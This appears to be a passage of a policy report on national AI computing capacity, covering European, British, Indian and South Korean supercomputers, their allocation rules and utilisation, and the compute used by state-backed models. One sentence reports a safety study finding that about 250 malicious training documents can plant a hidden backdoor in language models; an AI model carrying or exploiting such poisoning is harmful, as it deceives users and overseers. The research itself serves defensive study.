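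JUPITER and LUMI belong to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. The JUPITER test, the largest in the table, used a weather-forecasting model. Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026), in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*, ran a 2.4-billion-parameter model on 20,480 chips with a scaling efficiency of 74 per cent. Training it to completion would have taken too long, so they trained a smaller model on 1,536 chips, for about 12 days by their figures. The test shows that nearly the whole machine can work on one model for a short time. It is weaker evidence that the machine could sustain a language-model run lasting months, in which faults have time to accumulate.

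Documented language-model runs on other European systems used a few hundred chips each. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 trillion operations per second per chip on JUPITER and its prototype, or 32 to 40 per cent of peak, for all but its smallest model. France's Jean Zay has 1,456 H100s in its newest section. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training the model there took 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months. That is an average of roughly 270 chips. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes training in Munich that used up to 512 of Nvidia's newer B200s and kept the expert-parallel traffic inside eight-chip nodes because the links between nodes are slower. Isambard-AI has ten times as many chips on one network as the Munich training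 used, but the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives no job size.

Sharing a network can also slow a job that has enough chips. On Leonardo, an Italian EuroHPC machine with 13,824 older Nvidia A100s, Raffi and colleagues submitted mixture-of-experts jobs of about 1,000 GPUs through the ordinary queue. The scheduler scattered them across more than ten sections of the machine, and traffic from other users slowed them by up to 65 per cent on average. Jobs of the same kind that stayed within three sections showed no such slowdown. A state that wants to train a large model therefore has to reserve neighbouring nodes, as Switzerland did, and grant enough GPU-hours.

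South Korea's documented cluster consists of 63 ordinary eight-chip servers, with 60 for training and three spare. Lablup recorded 17 failures there in 55 days. Tests on two to four servers went well, but a training job on all 60 took more than eight hours to start because the servers sent the storage system too many small, scattered requests. Five organisations had to compare their data to find the cause, and their changes cut the wait to under eight minutes.

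Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems connect 72 GPUs through one internal network, which is many times faster than the links between ordinary servers. A 32-chip copy of the Llama model would fit inside one rack, so only the gradient exchange would use the slower network outside. In Raffi and colleagues' tests on such a rack, other jobs almost never slowed training by more than 1.5 per cent. But a run on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 140 racks and a fast network between them. The announced totals of chips and megawatts for the Gulf states' Blackwell sites are not enough to determine whether such a network exists or how large a share one job could use.

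### Single systems and sums

Alps, JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and Isambard-AI each count as one training system, because each one's main GPUs all share a fast network. This doesn't show how much of each system a single job could hold for months, and only Alps has a record of one job holding thousands of chips for that long. EuroHPC's combined total adds together separate machines in different countries. The roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents that South Korea rented for its model competition are probably a combined total too, since the competing teams had to share them.

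India has the largest total of this kind, with more than 38,000 GPUs available through a single government portal, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. But Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 14 successful bidders, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. Even one small provider, E2E Networks, committed about 1,256 GPUs of five types, including 700 H100s, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Chips of different types run at different speeds and often need different software, so a single job cannot easily combine them.

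The largest block of GPUs that a provider has described in detail is much smaller than the programme's total. Yotta (2025), an Indian data-centre company, committed 8,192 H100s to the programme, to arrive in phases. It had earlier planned an InfiniBand cluster of 16,384 GPUs at one site near Mumbai, according to a company announcement carried by AAP. If Yotta has put all 8,192 on one InfiniBand network, India has a training system in roughly the same class as Alps. The remaining 30,000 GPUs would let more teams work at once but would not allow a larger single job.

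Ordinary links between data centres would be too slow for pooled national clusters to work as one system. The Swiss centre's total external connection carries 400 gigabits per second. Sending one set of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model over it would take 2.8 seconds, half as long as a full training step on Alps, even with no other traffic. Each transfer would take proportionally longer for a larger model, though the sites could reduce the total transfer time by using methods that exchange updates less often.

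### From 4,000 chips to 100,000

The Alps record gives little evidence of how a machine 20 times the size of its largest job would behave, because some faults rarely appear in small tests. During later reinforcement learning on Alps, jobs sometimes crashed because two programs on the same node picked the same network address. The chance of this was about 0.6 per cent at small scale but 78 per cent on 256 nodes, since one collision on any node would crash the whole job.

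One very large training run can be a poor guide to how reliably a larger one will run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean one failure every 50 minutes, but Meta puts the actual interval at 18 minutes. Restarting also takes longer at that size, up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 per cent. Meta raised this to 80 per cent with software that rebuilds only the affected copy of the model while the other copies keep training.

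JUPITER has fewer chips than Meta's 32,000-GPU job used, so its size alone should not rule out a run across most of the machine. Without something like Meta's newer method, a European gigafactory with 100,000 chips would lose more than half its time to failures. Utilisation matters just as much for a state trying to come within a factor of five of the frontier. The estimate of 65,000 H100s for such a run assumed 40 per cent utilisation. At the 20 per cent that Alps averaged over 90 days, the state would need about 130,000, or 32 times as many chips as the largest Swiss job used.

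## Who gets time on national machines

A machine that can run one large job will train a large model only if its owner gives one team enough time. Operators of public machines allocate time in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Access rules limit how much time a project may receive, but records of how much projects used are much less complete. Officials sometimes describe a chip as "in use" once they have assigned it, whether or not it is running.

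### What Isambard-AI's rules allow

Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 H100-class GH200 chips. It is the largest part of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines that British researchers and companies can apply to use. Williams (2025), in *The Isambards*, reports that the science ministry allocates most of the machine's computing time and that the university has 5 per cent. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, handles the applications.

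The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes open to general applicants. Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government fund, have a fourth route and can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100-class chip performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour in 16-bit arithmetic. The table uses this rate to convert the largest award on each route to FLOP.

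| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | Equivalent time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 2 hours |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | 4 hours |
| Sovereign AI Unit, for companies it backs | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |
| AI Open Access, for priority areas of science | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 11 days |
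| *Whole machine, for comparison* | 11.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 90 days |

The largest award provides about a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a five-hundredth of the working figure for the frontier in late 2026. These awards are more than enough for smaller jobs. The largest would cover training two models like France's Lucie 7B, and even 20,000 GPU-hours would be enough to adapt a 400-billion-parameter model with ten billion tokens of new text.

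The rules also spread the time among many users. The 2026 *AI open access call* had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum, 50,000. Each project has a usage quota, so it cannot use up its hours by running on the whole machine for 11 days. Spread evenly over six months, 1.4 million GPU-hours equal about 320 chips running continuously. Companies must also pay part of their project's cost, because the compute may make up only 35 to 70 per cent of the total, depending on company size and the type of work.

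Applicants score one another's proposals, and UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and chooses partly at random among the strong ones. This is a reasonable way to share scarce computing time among scientists, but it would be a strange way to choose the developer of a national model.

### What projects did with the time

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Running all its chips for a full year would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours, so the average project received at most about 48,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about nine hours on the whole machine.

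The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten of these projects. BritLLM, also called UK-LLM and led by University College London, is the closest to a national language model. Its researchers train models from scratch that can use Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish as well as English, and study how far such models generalise from their training data or memorise it. They have used more than half a million GPU-hours, equivalent to just under four days of the whole machine. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what the larger Apertus model took.

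Two other projects with published figures were smaller. A Bristol team used 180,000 GPU-hours to train models that recognise what people are doing in first-person video, and researchers in Manchester and London used 50,000 to build more than 600 financial forecasting models. A third team used 384 GPU-hours (two days on eight GPUs) to adapt an existing weather model to predict air pollution.

Prima Mente, a company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit, received 1 million GPU-hours to develop models for diagnosing dementia. The university describes the company's latest model as having 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. If every parameter were active, training would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Llama 3.1 405B took and about 34 times what the award could supply. Either the model uses only a small part of its parameters on each token, or the company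 trained on far fewer than 80 trillion tokens, or it had a lot of compute beyond the award. The published numbers are not good evidence that Isambard-AI has hosted a run of that size.

Seven of the ten projects apply AI to other fields, such as heart disease, cancer and dairy farming. The other three, BritLLM and two studies of AI safety, all involved pretraining language models. In one of the safety studies, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in models of very different sizes. Experiments like this need many pretraining runs, but each can be far smaller than a frontier run.

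The university chose these ten stories for publicity, so they are not a representative sample. Their reported GPU-hours total about 1.7 million, less than 4 per cent of what the machine could have supplied in its first year. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the machine's director, gives a broader account in *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast marking the first anniversary. He says that most users work in AI research and development and that health is the largest area of application. At the time, a service for running trained models was only a prototype.

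Isambard-AI took time to fill up. Its first phase had 168 chips, and almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on it in the first five months of 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. That is about a sixth of what those chips could have supplied. Low use was partly by design, since Gilham (2024) ranks fast access above total utilisation so that researchers can try something immediately. By the summer of 2026, McIntosh-Smith said on a podcast that the complete machine was full all the time and every call was heavily oversubscribed, although a government official on the same podcast said it had not been completely full a few months earlier.

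### The European Union's larger awards

EuroHPC's AI Factories offer companies three kinds of award. Playground provides 5,000 GPU-hours, Fast Lane 10,000 to 50,000 and Large Scale 50,000 to 2.4 million, according to the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations (*Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers*, 2025). Small AI companies pay nothing, and other companies can buy time (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*). Adra (2025), a European association for AI and robotics, reports that the industrial track as a whole can take up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of time on its machines.

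Some machines allow larger allocations. On Spain's MareNostrum 5, one proposal can request 4,644,864 GPU-hours, according to a copy of the rules on the funding website Granted AI, but only 339,000 are available each month. A project lasting a year, the longest allowed, could therefore get at most 4.07 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 460 chips running continuously. At H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation, they would provide 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the 6.7 × 10²⁴ used for Apertus. The European rules therefore permit a company to train a model of that class if it uses all the available time for a year.

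Scientists have a separate track with awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. With four GPUs per node, the upper limit is 360,000 GPU-hours. Researchers who need more can apply for Extreme Scale access to JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo or MareNostrum 5. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* describes this route as open to every field of science, as well as industry and the public sector, so language-model projects have to compete with projects in climate simulation and particle physics. These limits show only what EuroHPC would consider granting, and AI developers may have received much less.

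### India's half-empty pool

The Indian government mostly does not own the chips in its national pool. It selects private cloud companies, sends approved users to them and pays part of the bill. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bangalore, reports that requests under 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic monthly approval, while larger ones go to a committee. The government advertises ₹65 an hour, but veda.ng, a website that compared the programme's official documents, found that this price applies to some entry-level chips. An H100 costs ₹134 an hour on a monthly contract.

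The best usage figures come from a letter the programme sent to its providers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which 12,638 (38 per cent) were assigned and 7,418 (22 per cent) were in use. The Takshashila Institution gives a higher figure of 15,114 in use out of around 40,000, with just over 300 users. That is also 38 per cent, so it probably counts assigned chips. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts actual use at a fifth, and attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

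More than three-quarters of the pool is idle, so a chip shortage cannot be stopping Indian teams from training larger models. The pool's mix of providers and chip types would still hinder one very large job, though.

One Indian award is far larger than any that Britain's rules provide for. Sarvam, a startup that the government chose to build a national language model, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months. If all of them ran the whole time, they would provide 18 million GPU-hours, 13 times Isambard-AI's largest award, and about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The reported bill of ₹2.47 billion works out at ₹137 per GPU-hour, very close to the listed price, which makes the reported size of the award credible.

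How much of such a bill the government pays is less clear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers the full cost of compute for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and 40 per cent for inference and applications. But the subsidy reported for Sarvam was 40 per cent.

### South Korea's small shares of a large stock

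South Korea's government has bought chips and placed them in the data centres of three cloud companies. The largest cluster has 510 servers, according to the OECD. At eight GPUs per server, that is 4,080 Nvidia B200s.

Ordinary users get a small fraction of this. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* reports that the first call limits each project to 256 H200s or 128 B200s for up to a year. Universities pay nothing and companies pay 5 to 10 per cent of the market price. Running 128 B200s for a year at 40 per cent utilisation would yield about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twice Britain's largest award, but the project would occupy only 3 per cent of the largest cluster.

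Most projects received less than the maximum. In the first round, 514 applicants asked for 13,712 GPUs, and the science ministry gave 4,224 to 159 projects, according to DigitalToday. Universities received 2,624, companies 1,288 and research institutes 312. The average was 27 GPUs per project.

Reports conflict on how many of South Korea's government GPUs are in use. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reported that 51.8 per cent of 10,104 GPUs were in use in September 2026, across 215 projects, but it relies on a Korean news agency citing unnamed industry sources. Two months later, CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) quoted the vice minister for science as saying that all 10,000 had arrived and were in use. Both reports could be right if the vice minister was counting assigned GPUs as in use.

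Parliamentary audit data are more precise but cover a much smaller scheme, in which the government leases GPUs from cloud companies and lends them mainly to industry. Nam and Han (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, report that 350 of the scheme's 478 GPUs (73 per cent) had an operating rate below 50 per cent in 2026, as did 443 of 620 in 2025. The ministry replied that rates vary a great deal with users' schedules, but did not explain how it had measured them. Such rates would be unremarkable if it measured speed, since even good training runs seldom exceed half of a chip's peak, but would mean a lot of waste if it measured the share of time that chips were busy. Nam and Han also point out that many small companies and university laboratories lack people who can run a job across many GPUs.

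The government has since tightened its rules. From 2027, it will review any project whose chip utilisation stays below 20 per cent for two months in a row, and can reassign the chips, according to Lee (2026) in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*.

### Research, training and inference

The claim that national clusters mostly serve research and inference is much better supported for research than for inference. Research clearly dominates the British records, and universities received the largest share in South Korea's first round. Isambard-AI, however, had no full inference service after a year of operation, and India's programme subsidises inference but has not published how much of its computing pool inference uses. South Korea also lends out domestically made chips intended for inference, but only 26 of the 201 it assigned in 2025 had reached the service stage when the ministry reported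 to parliament.

Research and training also overlap. BritLLM, the safety studies and the financial forecasting project were all research projects that trained models from scratch. They differ from a frontier developer's work in scale. Most national clusters divide their time into awards that can train or adapt many modest models, and very few projects receive enough time to train a large one.

### Could a government reserve a whole machine?

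Governments chose these limits and could change them if they wanted a large model. Britain's rules already let UKRI and the ministry pause any project on the AI Research Resource to make room for "urgent national requirements". BritLLM had something close to a reserved machine for a time. McIntosh-Smith recalls its team "filling it up" before the official opening.

Other governments have gone further. Switzerland gave Apertus up to 38 per cent of the main chips on Alps, and South Korea set aside about 6,000 B200s for the teams in its national model competition, according to Lokmat Times. India's award to Sarvam equalled a third of all the chips the programme had assigned in the letter to providers. These are good precedents for giving a few developers thousands of chips for months, but no single developer got a whole national machine for a 90-day run.

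South Korea is the best case for the argument that allocation is what holds states back. Lee reports that the government will have 16,832 GPUs for its own programmes in 2027, which the ministry counts as equivalent to 23,688 B200s. That is about 59,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were used to train one model for 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic, they would deliver around 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a third of the working figure for today's frontier. But they are spread across several companies' data centres, and the last of them go into service in June 2027. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, coming within a factor of five of the frontier would by then take about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reserving every chip for one model would bring South Korea close to that level, but it would probably still fall short.

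A larger national computing centre is due to open in the country's south-west at the end of 2028. Kim (2026) reports in *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'* that the government has not disclosed what discounts users will get or how it will protect the public interest there. It is therefore too early to judge whether one developer could take over much of the centre.

The exchange would be much worse for Britain. Reserving Isambard-AI for 90 days would use a quarter of its annual capacity and interrupt hundreds of projects. In return, the country could train a model with somewhat less compute than GPT-4 used if it trained in 16-bit arithmetic, or somewhat more in 8-bit. The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 at a cost of £1 billion, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Even if that means twenty times as many chips as Isambard-AI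 has, all working on one job, they would deliver about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, well over a hundred times as much.

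## Models that states have trained from scratch

Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have backed large language models since 2023, and developers have reported enough to estimate the compute used to train many of them. None of the ten training runs compared here used as much as a fifth of the frontier's compute, and none since the start of 2025 used more than about 1.3 per cent.

Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters instead of those of a model someone else has trained. This gives the developer control over the design and the data but does not end all reliance on foreign work. For example, the telecoms company SK Telecom used open models to generate part of the training text for A.X K1, its first model in South Korea's national programme (SK Telecom, *A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). For its next model, A.X K2, the largest source of English web text was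 a collection published by Nvidia (SK Telecom, *A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Ten published runs

The table gives the compute used for pretraining, calculated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, except for Apertus, whose developers published their own estimate. The last column compares each run with GPT-4 for 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Llama 3.1 405B for 2024 (3.8 × 10²⁵), Grok 4 for 2025 (5 × 10²⁶) and the working figure of 10²⁷ for 2026. A dash means the figure is unknown.

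| Model | State's role | Chips and supplier | Duration | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE, 2023 | Government research institute | Up to 4,096 A100s, rented from Amazon | — | 3.5 | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B, Japan, 2024 | National research institute | Rented cloud GPUs | — | 2.1 | 172 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
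| Apertus 70B, Switzerland, 2025 | Public universities | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200s, state-owned | Several months | 15 | 70 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |
| K2-V2, UAE, 2025 | State-backed university | — | — | 12 | 70 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| A.X K1, South Korea, 2025 | National contest | 1,024, then 1,536 H200s, from the company | 73 days | 10 | 33 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| EuroLLM-22B, EU, 2025 | EU-funded project | H100s on a public machine | — | 4 | 22 | 5.3 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
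| A.X K2, South Korea, 2026 | National contest | 512 B200s, probably from the state | 70 days | 8.2 | 33 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Solar Open 2, South Korea, 2026 | National contest | GPUs with state support | — | 12 | 15 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.1% |
| Motif 3, South Korea, 2026 | National contest | B200s, probably from the state | — | 12.5 | 13 | 9.9 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Sarvam 105B, India, 2026 | National programme | Subsidised GPUs from private providers | — | 12 | 10 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.07% |

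These totals exclude post-training. Several of the 2026 models went through long reinforcement learning, and their developers trained as many as a dozen specialist versions before merging them into one. The true shares for those models are therefore somewhat higher, but post-training would have had to use hundreds of times as much compute as pretraining to bring any of them near the frontier.

### Apertus 70B, on a state's own machine

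Apertus is the clearest case of a state doing everything itself. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, on the centre's own machine, Alps. Every one of its 70 billion parameters is active on every token, so the calculation is simple:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7 per cent higher. They also report about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, or 2.2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by that time gives 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about 32 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak. This agrees well with the speed engineers measured on Alps, so the published figures are consistent.

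The 6 million GPU-hours exclude time lost to failures, loading the model and slow early runs. The realistic 90-day schedule on 4,096 chips would take 8.8 million GPU-hours.

Apertus's developers had goals besides the highest test scores. They gave about 40 per cent of the training data to languages other than English, covered 1,811 languages in all, and removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even from archives collected before the opt-out. They also published the code, the data recipes and intermediate versions of the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model, but few models qualify as fully open, because most developers of strong downloadable models keep their training data secret. The developers of its successor acknowledge that fully open models still trail those with secret training data.

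### A.X K1, on a company's chips

SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months for the South Korean contest. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active on each token, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The three training stages that the company describes add up to 9.3 trillion tokens, which would lower the total to 1.8 × 10²⁴.

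SK Telecom had planned to use more compute, 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by running 1,024 H200s for 75 days at 384 trillion operations per second each. In an early test on 64 servers, each chip reached only 95 trillion, because the model's experts were spread over 32 chips and the cloud network between servers handled the traffic poorly. Keeping each group of experts on eight chips and splitting the layers into more blocks raised the speed to 261 trillion. Using 8-bit arithmetic and combining some calculations raised it to 302 trillion, still a fifth below the plan. SK Telecom made up the difference by expanding to 1,536 chips after several days.

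Those chips ran for about 73 days in total, or 9.7 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 2.0 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 21 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The simple formula leaves out some of the model's calculations, so the true figure is probably a little higher, but still close to the roughly 20 per cent that Apertus would average over its 90-day schedule. Two capable teams with different machines got about half the utilisation that estimates of national capacity usually assume.

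In SK Telecom's own tests, A.X K1 outscored the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6 on competition mathematics but trailed them on reasoning over long documents. It scored 89.8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, against 88.4 and 86.0, and 36.0 on the long-document test, against 53.3 and 54.3. SK Telecom attributes most of the gap to having less compute and a smaller pretraining run.

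The government funded the project, but the chips for this run evidently came from SK Telecom. Kan and colleagues report that in the contest's first round, the state rented computing power from SK Telecom and another contestant, Naver, for the three teams that needed it.

### What Apertus 1.5 changed

For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, the Swiss developers continued pretraining the existing Apertus models rather than training a larger one from scratch (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used in the original run. The new version accepts images and sound, can reason at length before it answers, and handles four times as much text at once.

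The improvements are uneven. On single-step tests of calling software tools, the larger model's score rose from 58.0 to 70.1 per cent, just below the 71.6 per cent of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. On short factual questions, its share of wrong answers rose from 54.0 to 59.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues say they did not design its post-training for agentic use, meaning long tasks in which a model acts through software. The leading laboratories have made a great deal of progress in that area.

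The Apertus team also had to share Alps, a national machine. For about two weeks, another project needed all of it, so the team could train only at night and on weekends. The larger model's training run ended before using all the planned image and sound data, which is one reason the model does worse than the 8-billion-parameter version on several image and sound tests.

According to the project's accounts, it received 9 million GPU-hours, of which the logged pretraining runs for both models used about 2 million. The rest went to post-training, tests, experiments and unrecorded phases. A state that plans only for the compute in a model's published training run could therefore end up with a quarter or less of what it needs.

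### South Korea's contest

South Korea has the most developed programme for training national models, which it runs as an elimination contest. In June 2025 the government announced a project to develop models that Korean organisations could train, change and operate without a foreign laboratory. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the AI subsidiary of the games company NC, and the startup Upstage. It planned to eliminate one team about every six months and give that team's resources to the others. The two teams left at the end of 2026 would receive more support to enlarge their models during 2027.

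The state supports the teams with computing power, data and money for recruiting researchers. In the first round it spent about $45 million on data, most of it on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. The judges award 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user testing.

The first round, in January 2026, ended in a dispute. NC's team finished last and left as planned, but the government also disqualified Naver for using vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate, usually much smaller network that turns images or sound into a form the language model can use. Kan and colleagues report that the rules on foreign components were unclear until after teams submitted their models. The government then decided that teams could copy a foreign design but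 had to train every component themselves from newly initialised parameters. Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but it remained disqualified.

This episode is weak evidence about Naver's ability to train a large model, because the objection was not about the language model itself. It shows how strictly South Korea defines independence, since many developers elsewhere would consider borrowing an encoder a sensible way to save time.

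The government held an extra competition to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, which had split off from the software company Moreh in February 2025.

### The second-round models

All four teams released new models in July 2026. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, more than A.X K1, but both models activate 33 billion for each token. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens, so the run took about 18 per cent less compute than its predecessor. It needed only 512 chips, because each B200 did about 2.6 times as much useful work per second as an H200 had done in the earlier run. SK Telecom still reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, mainly from better data. The company had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens but had only enough compute to train on half that many.

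Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Upstage copied 2.3 per cent of the parameters from its previous model. In a test on a slightly smaller version, this reduced the training needed to reach a given level of error from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The saving of about 9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the full run. Unless the saving kept growing, Solar Open 2 was in practice trained from scratch.

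Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 70.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its predecessor scored 15.4 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73.8. Solar Open 2 was further behind on hard command-line tasks, with 28.3 per cent against 41.7 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. It had the highest average of the six models tested on nine Korean benchmarks. But Upstage ran all these tests itself and designed three of the Korean ones. The main comparisons cover only open-weight models with fewer than 320 billion parameters, and the only closed models in the Korean tests are small, cheap ones. The results put Solar Open 2 among the better models of its size but give little idea of how far it is from the best models of any size.

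Motif 3 used the least compute of the three models with published figures. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) gives 13.2 billion active parameters and about 12.5 trillion training tokens, or 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, half the figure for A.X K1. LG instead greatly enlarged its model, K-EXAONE 2.0. In *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*, Ahn and Seo (2026) report that Lim Woo-hyung, the co-head of LG AI Research, defended this as unavoidable because small models alone could not close the gap with the largest technology companies. He acknowledged that LG's improvement since the first round might look modest.

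### The August 2026 results

On 18 August the science ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. It published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The scores below are from Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
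| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results but came last with both experts and users. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent combination of several tests, while the other three models scored above 31. The ministry said that Motif's score placed its model tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Kan and colleagues call the eliminated model the best open one from outside China, which would put it ahead of the American open models of the time.

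The vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had shown outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application. SK Telecom's model was already used in large commercial services, and Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum. Usability and practical use are reasonable aims for public money, but judging teams on them meant that South Korea withdrew support from the team with the best test results, so the contest is only partly a search for the most capable model.

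Among the three models with published compute figures, those trained with less compute scored higher on benchmarks, with Motif using the least and SK Telecom the most. LG, the fourth team, had bet on size and scored lowest of all. Four teams are too few to establish a rule, and differences in post-training could explain much of the pattern. Still, at this scale, good methods evidently mattered more than a 1.6-fold difference in pretraining compute.

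### Plans for a frontier-level model

Lee reports that the government planned to provide the three remaining teams with about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. These numbers are probably per team, because four teams sharing 768 chips would have had fewer than 200 each, and A.X K2 alone used 512. With 1,000 each, the three teams would hold about half of the 6,000 B200s that Lokmat Times reported were set aside for the contest.

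At the speed SK Telecom achieved with A.X K2, 1,000 B200s would deliver about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is two and a half times the compute used to train its last model, but 0.4 per cent of the working figure for the frontier. Combining all three teams' chips would raise the share to 1.2 per cent.

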